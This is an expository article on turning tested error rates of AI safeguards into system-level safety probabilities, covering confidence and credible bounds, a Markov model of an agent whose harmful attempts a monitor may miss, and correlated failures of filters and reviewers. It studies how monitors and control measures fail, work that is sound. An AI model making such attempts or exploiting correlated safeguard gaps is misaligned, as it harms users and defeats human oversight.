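# Carrying statistical uncertainty about error rates into AI safety probabilities

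## What a claimed safety probability rests on

A safety probability for an AI system is a statement such as "the chance of a serious failure is below one in ten thousand". Assessors can't observe this probability directly, so they compute it from quantities they can test, chiefly error rates, such as how often a filter lets a dangerous request through or a monitor misses a harmful action. They measure each rate on a finite set of trials, so each rate is uncertain, and this makes the probability for the whole system uncertain too, often more so. The methods for tracking this uncertainty come from statistics and from reliability engineering, where engineers assessed reactor and aircraft software long before anyone tested a language model.

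A claimed safety probability usually belongs to a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. The top statement of a safety case may be a system-level claim, which is a statement about the probability that the whole system causes a defined harm over a defined exposure (the number of decisions, tasks or attempts covered). For example, "The chance that this agent leaks customer records at least once in 10,000 tasks is below 1%" is a system-level claim, and it would have no definite meaning without the number of tasks.

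In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) compared the European, Chinese and American frameworks for regulating AI and found that none of them states acceptable risk in measurable terms. In civil aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour.

### The rate in the test and the rate in use

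Suppose testers give a classifier 300 dangerous requests, drawn at random from the kind it will receive in use, and it flags every one. The share of errors in the test is zero, but the classifier's error rate is the long-run share of such requests that it fails to flag, which is still unknown.

If the classifier's true error rate is 1%, it handles any one request correctly with probability 0.99, and 300 in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. Roughly one in twenty such classifiers would therefore make no errors in the test. At a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance of making no errors is 74%, so the test hardly distinguishes such a classifier from a perfect one.

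*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many trials are needed to keep the chance that a system with a given harm rate passes all of them below 5%. The answer is 299 trials for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 29,956 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight AI evaluation suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items, so a clean run on any one of them cannot support a claim that the harm rate is below 0.01% at that standard.

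This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases the system will meet. The second assumption is part of what an error rate means. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a claim that a train's camera detects people on the tracks with a given sensitivity refers to people in the expected operating environment. Reliability engineers describe that environment with an operational profile, a distribution over the inputs that users will send. Kaur notes that without some assumption linking the test inputs to the profile, a test with no errors puts no upper limit on the error rate in deployment.

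### Estimates, intervals and bounds

The simplest summary of a test is a point estimate, a single value that stands in for the unknown rate. It is usually failures divided by trials, which for the classifier is 0/300, or zero. Few people would believe the true rate is zero, and the estimate would be the same if the testers had run only three trials without a failure.

A confidence interval is a range that does depend on the number of trials. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give the defining property: if analysts compute 95% intervals again and again in valid applications, 95% of the intervals on average will contain the true value. Safety work mostly needs only the top end, since nobody worries that a system may be too safe. A one-sided upper bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error on that side. For the classifier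 it is the largest rate that would still yield a clean record at least 5% of the time, which comes to just under 1%. (A common shortcut for zero failures in n trials is 3/n.)

The 95% describes the procedure. It is not the probability that the true rate lies under this particular bound, because in this framework the true rate is fixed and only the bound varies between tests. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls treating the 95% as that probability the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and attributes it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. The error is very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings of statistical results in every group,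 including trained researchers and statistics teachers.

Anyone who wants a probability for the rate itself has to use Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution expressing belief about the rate before the test, and updates it on the results. A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the updated probability. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 300 trials without an error, 95% of the updated probability lies below 0.99%. This is almost the same as the confidence bound, but it expresses belief about the classifier and depends on a prior that others may reject.

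"95% confidence that the rate is below 1%" differs from "the probability of failure is 1%". The first statement gives a limit on the rate and a degree of confidence in that limit. It doesn't specify how far below 1% the rate may be, or how far above 1% it may be in the remaining 5%. The second gives a single probability that the next case fails. Under the even prior, the chance that the classifier fails on the next request is 1 in 302, or about 0.33%, which is a third of the bound.

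The probability of failure on the next request can also be far above the bound. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1% and commits to nothing else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how to find the worst case, which is a 95% chance that the rate is 1% and a 5% chance that failure is certain. The probability of failure on the next request is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or nearly 6%. The same 95% claim is compatible with both 0.33% and 6%, depending on what else the assessor believes about the rate.

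### Chance and ignorance

Bishop and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty that are mixed together in these figures. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in outcomes. Even someone who knew that a filter misses exactly 1% of dangerous requests could not tell which one it would miss next. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, in this case about what the miss rate is. More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

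Their main example is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. This measure suits equipment that stands idle until something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. A monitor that must catch an AI agent's rare harmful actions is in much the same position. If a system handles 4,602 representative demands without failure, and the testers would recognise any failure, they can claim with 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³.

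In the early 1990s, the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, depended on the claimed failure probability of the software in its primary protection system. The software was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware system for which a stronger reliability claim could be justified. The regulators accepted the weaker figure. Nobody had stated how confident they were in either number, or how confident they needed to be. After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing supported the weaker claim.

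Doubts also accumulate across an argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about AI misuse for cyberattacks, in which all seven components had to hold. An assessor who treats the components as independent needs about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare the problem to a weather forecast, which may itself be a probability, while the forecaster's record is a separate reason to trust it more or less.

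Some safety engineers object to assigning failure probabilities to AI systems at all. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that hardware parts fail at random while software fails systematically, from a cause that only a design change can remove, and that failure rates are therefore the wrong measure. Bishop and colleagues had answered an older form of this argument. In their view, "systematic" means only that the program fails again whenever the same circumstances recur, and the uncertainty lies in which circumstances cause failure and when they will arise. That seems a sound reply to the charge that the probabilities are meaningless, but it does not address Khlaaf's other complaint, that measuring a failure rate does little to uncover the design fault behind it. The case for probability is stronger still for language models,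 because the same prompt can produce different answers. Kaur cites a prompt from Anthropic's tests of Claude 2 that disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses.

### A system drawn as a chain

An analyst needs some way to get from the error rates of a system's parts to a probability for the whole system. One way is to use a Markov chain, which models the system as a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there.

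A simple model of an AI agent has three states: "working", "attempt" and "harm". The agent starts in "working". At each step it stays there with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 it moves to "attempt", where it tries to do something harmful. A monitor then checks the action. The monitor's miss rate, the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, is 5%, so the agent moves from "attempt" to "harm" with probability 0.05 and back to "working" with probability 0.95. Once in "harm", the agent stays there.

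The chance that the agent goes from "working" to "harm" in two steps is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. The chance that it reaches "harm" within 1,000 steps is about 39%. Suppose the 5% miss rate comes from a test in which the monitor missed 5 cases out of 100. A monitor with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 5 or fewer about 6% of the time, so the test does not quite rule out that rate at the usual 95% level. With a 10% miss rate, the chance of reaching "harm" within 1,000 steps is 63%.

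Where the arrows in the chain lead matters as much as the numbers on them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous multi-step task as a chain of this kind. It finds that the same clean test record supports very different claims depending on how far back a failed attempt sends the agent.

### From flight software to AI evaluation

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the classic statement of how little testing can establish. It addresses requirements like aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. That limit is less strict than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years.

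They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer begins with no view about that rate. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of a thousand more. Before anyone can claim an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the software must run for a billion hours without failing, which takes more than 100,000 years. Similarly, under a uniform prior, the classifier with 300 clean trials has an even chance of getting through about 300 more.

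A strong prior would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on the prior. Someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe the claim before the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that might justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming a neutral prior. After eight successes, that is only 90%. Redundant versions of a program, written by separate teams, tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its environment, and the description may be wrong. Combining these kinds of evidence helps a little. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the obstacle is "the paucity of evidence", and that better mathematics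 would not remove it.

Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that what one can claim depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Many readers had thought the earlier paper set a fixed limit, such as a probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but they denied this. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt was about whether the test equipment and the judge of each result could be trusted. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more weight on confidence and epistemic uncertainty.

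Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to machine learning in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide a safety target for a whole vehicle into requirements on its parts, and state the classifier's requirement as a probability of misclassification per random input. Evaluators of language models took up these statistics more recently. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual method of computing intervals relies on the central limit theorem and so needs large independent samples, which these evaluations rarely have. AI is in some respects easier to test than flight software, since a thousand prompts cost far less than a thousand flying hours. But Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model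 after the assessment, in which case the test record describes a system no longer in use.

Carrying the uncertainty from the tests to the system-level claim takes five steps:

1. Write the claim as a formula in the error rates and the exposure.
2. Put an interval on each error rate.
3. Carry the intervals through the formula. Parametric model checking does this by computing the probability of an event in a Markov chain as an algebraic formula in its unknown probabilities. Interval model checking finds the lowest and highest probability of the event when the analyst knows only a range for each arrow.
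4. Bring in evidence from before the tests, for instance by conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that still agrees with the few beliefs the assessor can justify.
5. Add doubt about the tests and about the model itself.

In AI safety, the steps apply to tests of whether a model can complete a dangerous task and to decisions about a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. They also apply to control evaluations, which test how well safeguards would catch harmful actions if the AI system attempted them.

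## Writing the claim as a formula in the error rates

Nobody can calculate the probability that "our safeguards reliably stop dangerous requests" without knowing what counts as a failure and how many requests the claim covers. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and they warn that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. To make a claim calculable, an analyst has to name the harm, the unit (a decision, a task, an attacker's campaign or a year), the exposure in those units, and the chain of events that must all happen before the harm occurs.

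Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, writes the probability of harm per unit of exposure as the probability that the system fails multiplied by the probability that the failure leads to harm after the safeguards have acted. The second probability is conditional on a failure, so it has to come from tests in which a failure has already happened. For misuse, the product is the probability that somebody makes an attempt multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. The probability of an attempt is hard to estimate because people respond to the system and its controls.

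Dong and colleagues find the chain using two tools from traditional safety engineering. A hazard and operability study systematically examines the ways operation could depart from the design. A fault tree then traces each harm back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

### Formulas for combining events

Suppose each of n occasions has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is

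1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When np is small, this is close to np, the expected number of failures, but the difference grows as np does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives a harmful output once per million queries and receives a million queries a day. They treat the formula and np as both roughly 1. The model averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

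The formula uses a single p, although *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that the probability of a bad output differs from query to query. Using the average for p still gives the right answer if the test and later use both draw queries independently from the same operational profile. However, a small test may contain none of the riskiest queries.

If any one of several pathways is enough to cause the harm, the sum of their probabilities is a safe upper limit on the probability of harm, even when the overlap between pathways is unknown. The sum is exact if no two pathways can occur together, and too high otherwise.

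The probability that several safeguards all miss a case is the product of their miss rates, where each rate after the first is the rate among the cases that every earlier safeguard missed. If the safeguards miss cases independently, the formula can use each safeguard's miss rate over all cases instead.

### A filter and a reviewer

A company screens inputs to an AI model with an automatic filter, and a reviewer checks whatever the filter lets through. In testing, the filter missed 3 of 1,000 hazardous inputs. In a separate test, the reviewer missed 2 of 200. The company expects 10,000 hazardous inputs a year and wants to know the chance that at least one gets past both.

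The point estimates are 0.003 for the filter and 0.01 for the reviewer. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003. Over the year, the chance of at least one joint miss is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%.

If one hazardous input in 100,000 arrives in an uploaded file that neither the filter nor the reviewer checks, this second pathway adds 0.00001 to the rate, and the chance for the year rises to 33%.

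Multiplying the rates saves a lot of testing. To show directly that the joint miss rate is below 0.00003, testers would need about 100,000 hazardous inputs without a joint miss, whereas the two separate tests used 1,200 inputs in total. But this saving depends on the misses being independent, which neither test measured.

### When the unit changes between test and claim

Suppose the company receives a million requests a year, of which 10,000 are hazardous. The figure of 0.00003 is a rate per hazardous input, so the expected number of misses is 0.3 a year. An analyst who multiplies the rate by all million requests will predict 30. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it understates the misses. If the filter instead missed about 3 hazardous inputs in every 100,000 requests of ordinary traffic, it would miss about 30 a year, and an analyst who applied that rate to only the 10,000 hazardous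 inputs would predict 0.3.

The same system also has different joint miss rates in different units: 0.003% per hazardous input, about 0.03% per campaign of ten such inputs, and 26% per year.

Angell and colleagues measured how much a change of unit can matter by giving language models 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 varied answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The single-answer rate describes a user who asks once, while the 10,000-answer rate describes one who can keep asking.

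The definition of failure can also change. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) defines a failure as any response that the judge does not label safe and coherent, which includes gibberish. The resulting failure rate is a reasonable measure of reliability, but multiplying it by a year's traffic would not give the expected number of harmful answers.

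### Dropping independence

Without independence, the two miss rates only place limits on the joint rate. These are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ probability that both miss ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The joint rate for the filter and the reviewer can be anywhere from 0, if they never miss the same input, to 0.003, if the reviewer misses everything the filter misses. At 0.003, the company should expect 30 misses a year, and at least one is almost certain. The upper limit is the filter's own miss rate, so without evidence about dependence, adding the reviewer doesn't lower the worst-case rate.

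Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact joint rate in terms of the correlation ρ between the two sets of errors:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both rates are small, the second term soon swamps the first. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Reviewer's miss rate on inputs the filter missed | Correlation | Joint miss rate | Expected misses a year | Chance of at least one |
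|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.00008 | 0.8 | 57% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 3 | 95% |
| 46% | 0.25 | 0.0014 | 14 | over 99.99% |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.003 | 30 | over 99.99% |

Even a correlation of 0.05, negligible in most research, raises the joint rate tenfold here. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of pairs of language models judging the same false statements. Those models erred far more often than this filter and reviewer, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it gives little reason to assume a correlation near zero.

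Dependence between errors can also reduce risk. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 19% if they are independent and 10% if they always fail together. The chance that both fail rises from 1% to 10%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves the general result for errors that tend to occur together. Assuming that such errors are independent therefore overstates the risk for a task that any single error would ruin, but understates it for safeguards that back each other up.

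### Why safeguards fail together

In a classic 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-warning program without consulting one another, then ran every version on a million test cases. Each program succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some parts of the problem were hard. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees.

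In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They counted 429 shared failures, compared with an expected 115, and traced many of them to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases per million for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

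When the same inputs are hard for both safeguards, their misses are dependent even if neither safeguard influences the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the mathematics, which goes back to the reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee. The joint miss rate is the product of the two average rates plus the covariance of the two rates across inputs, which is positive when the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose 1% of hazardous inputs are disguised unusually well. The filter misses 30% of these and none of the rest, which gives its overall rate of 0.003. The reviewer misses 10% of the disguised inputs and about 0.9% of the others, which gives 0.01 overall. Because these overall rates are unchanged, both test results would look the same as before. But the joint rate is now 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0003, ten times the independent figure, and the chance of a miss in the year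 is 95%.

AI safeguards may also share training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping data as one cause. Those figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more similar as capability rose, and that the difficulty of the questions explained little of this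 trend.

Using a different model helps, but both agents can still fail on the same task far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave pairs of AI agents 6,000 retail and financial tasks. Two copies of one model both failed on 36.3% of tasks, where independence would have given 14.6%. When the second agent ran a model from another company, both failed on 33.1%, where independence would have given 14.0%. The second agent worked on the first one's output in these trials, so some errors may have spread to it. But strong dependence also appeared in trials where the agents worked separately.

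Safeguards can also share inputs. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) models panels of three AI reviewers that decide by majority vote. When a fault gave the reviewers the same false observation, the failure rate rose from 0.4% to 99.6%.

### Testing for dependence

The direct way to test whether two safeguards fail independently is to run both on the same cases and count how often both miss, only the first misses, only the second misses, and neither misses. Ghanem divides the observed rate of joint misses by the rate expected if the misses were independent. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio above 1 indicates that the safeguards tend to fail together.

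An analyst can't take this ratio from one system and use it for another, because its maximum depends on the miss rates. The two copies in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues have a ratio of 2.5, which is nearly the highest possible for agents that fail almost 40% of the time, whereas the ratio for the filter and the reviewer could reach 100. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore prefer the odds ratio, which has no such maximum. It compares the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed with the odds when the other has not.

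To test how the reviewer handles inputs that the filter missed, the company needs many hazardous inputs, because the filter misses so few. Collecting 100 missed inputs would take about 33,000 hazardous ones. Switching the filter off and sending random hazardous inputs to the reviewer doesn't help, since the filter would have caught nearly all of them. The reviewer should also see the same information in the test as in use. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software.

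With three or more components, even perfect data on every pair doesn't determine how often all of them succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two systems of three components with identical success rates and identical overlaps between pairs. All three components succeed together 39.2% of the time in one system and 33.0% in the other. Fitting a standard model of dependence to such data can produce a false bound. In their simulations, a lower bound that should have held 95% of the time held in 36% of runs with 250 tasks and in 1% of runs with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. They recommend searching all the joint distributions that fit the measured overlaps and reporting the worst case.

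### Finding the rate that matters most

Derivatives measure how strongly the result responds to each input, and by this measure the filter matters more than the reviewer. Under independence, raising the filter's miss rate by 0.001 adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of a miss in the year, while raising the reviewer's by the same amount adds about 2.

The ranking reverses once the analyst considers how far each rate might move. One more miss in the filter's test would raise its estimate from 0.003 to 0.004 and the yearly chance from 26% to 33%. One more miss in the reviewer's much smaller test would raise its estimate from 0.01 to 0.015 and the yearly chance from 26% to 36%. A derivative is useful only with a plausible range for the input, which for a tested rate means an interval.

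Varying the formula's inputs one at a time also shows the effect of quantities that nobody has tested. Doubling the number of hazardous inputs gives 45%. Increasing the reviewer's miss rate on inputs that the filter missed from 1% to 10% gives 95%. Dependence between the safeguards therefore has the largest effect in this example, and the company would learn more from testing them together than from enlarging either separate test. However, the method overlooks combined changes. One more miss in each test would give 45%, well above the result of either change alone.

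## Putting an interval on each error rate

The tests of the filter (3 misses in 1,000 hazardous inputs) and the reviewer (2 in 200) have so far given only point estimates. There are several methods for computing an interval from such tests, and their results differ most when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety work.

Most of the methods assume that a component with true error rate p fails k of n independent trials, so k follows a binomial distribution. The point estimate is p̂ = k/n. The allowance for error is α, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval.

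### Tests with no failures

If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises. The upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% upper bound after n trials with no errors is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and at 99% it becomes 4.6.

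Solving for n instead gives the number of clean trials needed for a chosen bound, ln(α)/ln(1 − p). At 95% confidence, this matches Kaur's figures of 299 trials for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Srivastava adds that 29 are enough for 10%. Kaur also applies the bound to existing safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound is 0.57%, about 1 in 174. With none in 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%.

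The rule of three gives a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so after n runs without a failure, the interval's upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. For 60 agent runs without a violation, Srivastava reports the two-sided figure of 6.0%. The one-sided bound for the same runs is 4.9%, so two developers with identical evidence could publish different numbers.

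### The normal approximation and Wilson's interval

The most familiar interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95%. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how much p̂ would vary between tests. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for evaluations with many questions.

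The normal approximation needs many failures as well as many trials, so it works badly when k is small. If a test finds no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, however few trials there were. For the filter, the interval runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, which includes impossible negative rates. The upper end is also too low, which is more dangerous. If the filter's true miss rate is 0.3%, about 20% of tests with 1,000 inputs will find at most one miss, and each of those tests will give an interval entirely below the true rate. That should happen in only 2.5% of tests.

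In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed an interval that avoids these faults. It contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error here comes from the candidate rate p, not from the observed p̂, so a clean test no longer produces a standard error of zero. Solving the inequality for p gives the two ends:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

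Wilson's interval always stays between 0 and 1.

### The exact interval and the Beta posterior

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, does without the normal approximation. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α/2. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have probability α/2. Both ends are quantiles of the Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over the range from 0 to 1:

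lower end = B(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper end = B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

Here B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the Beta(a, b) distribution. If k is 0, the lower end is 0. A one-sided upper bound uses α in place of α/2, and with no failures it reduces to 1 − α^(1/n).

Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage, the share of tests in which it contains the true rate, never falls below the stated level, whatever the true rate is. This guarantee makes the interval wider. Since k can only be a whole number, the coverage can't be exactly 95% at every rate, and it is usually higher.

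In the Bayesian method, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the updated distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). A 95% credible interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. The upper end equals the Clopper–Pearson upper end for a test with the same number of failures and one more success. With hundreds of trials, the two methods therefore give almost identical upper ends, although a different prior could move the credible interval a long way.

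The table gives the two-sided 95% intervals for the example. It includes Hoeffding's bound, which makes weaker assumptions than the others.

| Method | Filter (3 misses in 1,000) | Reviewer (2 misses in 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.04% to 0.64% | −0.38% to 2.4% |
| Wilson | 0.10% to 0.88% | 0.27% to 3.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.06% to 0.87% | 0.12% to 3.6% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.11% to 0.87% | 0.31% to 3.5% |
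| Hoeffding | 0% to 4.6% | 0% to 10.6% |

The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta posterior intervals have nearly the same upper ends, which matter most for safety. The upper end of the reviewer's exact interval is still thirty times its lower end.

### How the intervals perform in simulations

In a simulation the true rate is known, so researchers can count how often an interval contains it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports a large simulation study. The researchers drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the whole simulation five times.

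Normal intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test results, also fell short. They share the normal interval's worst fault, which is that they shrink to zero width when a test has no errors, because every resample has no errors either. Wilson intervals and credible intervals with a uniform prior contained the true accuracy as often as stated at all four test sizes. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, and the paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

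In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran similar simulations for tests of 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and samples of real benchmark results. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail rate, and strongly advises against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items.

Neither study settles which interval to use for a rare failure. In the 2025 study, the main simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which guarantees that credible intervals contain the true accuracy at their stated rate on average. With other distributions, the credible intervals tended to be too wide. But the lowest error rate the study tested separately was 5%, far above the rates in most safety claims.

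For a rare failure, Wilson's method gives a one-sided upper bound that is slightly too low. After 300 clean trials its 95% upper bound is 0.89%, while the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound is 0.99%. A component with a true failure rate just above 0.89% would pass all 300 trials 6.8% of the time, not 5%. The difference is small, but an assessor who claims 95% confidence should be able to defend that number, so Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for an upper bound in a safety case, even though it gives a wider interval. Wilson is better for summarising a benchmark score, where errors in either direction matter equally. The Beta posterior is useful when an analyst wants a whole distribution for later calculations. The normal approximation is adequate when a test has produced many failures and many successes.

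### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1, including partial scores such as 0.4. It limits the chance that the observed average falls below the true one by t or more to at most exp(−2nt²). The one-sided upper bound is therefore

p̂ + √(ln(1/α)/2n)

The added term doesn't depend on p̂, so it has to be large enough for the most variable case, a component that fails half the time. For such a component, Hoeffding's interval is not much wider than the exact one. With 100 failures in 200 trials, the exact 95% interval runs from 43% to 57% and Hoeffding's from 40% to 60%. For rare failures, Hoeffding's bound is very loose. With the filter's 3 misses in 1,000, the one-sided upper bound is 0.77% by the exact method and 4.2% by Hoeffding's.

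The gap between the exact method and Hoeffding's inequality grows as the target error rate falls. If a test produces no errors, showing that the rate is below p with confidence 1 − α takes about ln(1/α)/p trials with the exact method and ln(1/α)/(2p²) with Hoeffding's inequality. At 95% confidence, a target of 1% takes 299 trials with the exact method and 14,979 with Hoeffding's. A target of 0.1% takes 2,995 with the exact method and about 1.5 million with Hoeffding's.

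Levy and Perl propose a certification scheme for regulators that relies on Hoeffding's inequality. They point out that it lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples would certify a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. That number is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, even if the system never fails, and testing that many images at a billion per second would take 73 years. The exact method would need 4.6 billion samples with no failures.

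For each image, Levy and Perl's tool estimates the probability that a small random disturbance makes the classifier fail, and then it averages these probabilities over many images. They use Hoeffding because the binomial formulas apply to counts of failures, not to averages of probabilities. But testers could apply one random disturbance to each random image and record a pass or a fail. The chance of failure would be the same average, and the exact bound would apply. In their case study of an automatic braking system, the limit of 10⁻⁹ is per hour of operation, but the tool measures failures per disturbed image.

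### Repeated runs on the same tasks

Every formula so far assumes independent trials. Evaluators often run each task several times because a model's answers vary, but results on the same task tend to be correlated. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so ten runs on one task are less informative than one run on each of ten tasks.

Miller brought a remedy from the social sciences into language-model evaluation. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of results from the same group, or cluster:

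SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are two different results from the same cluster, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If results within a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

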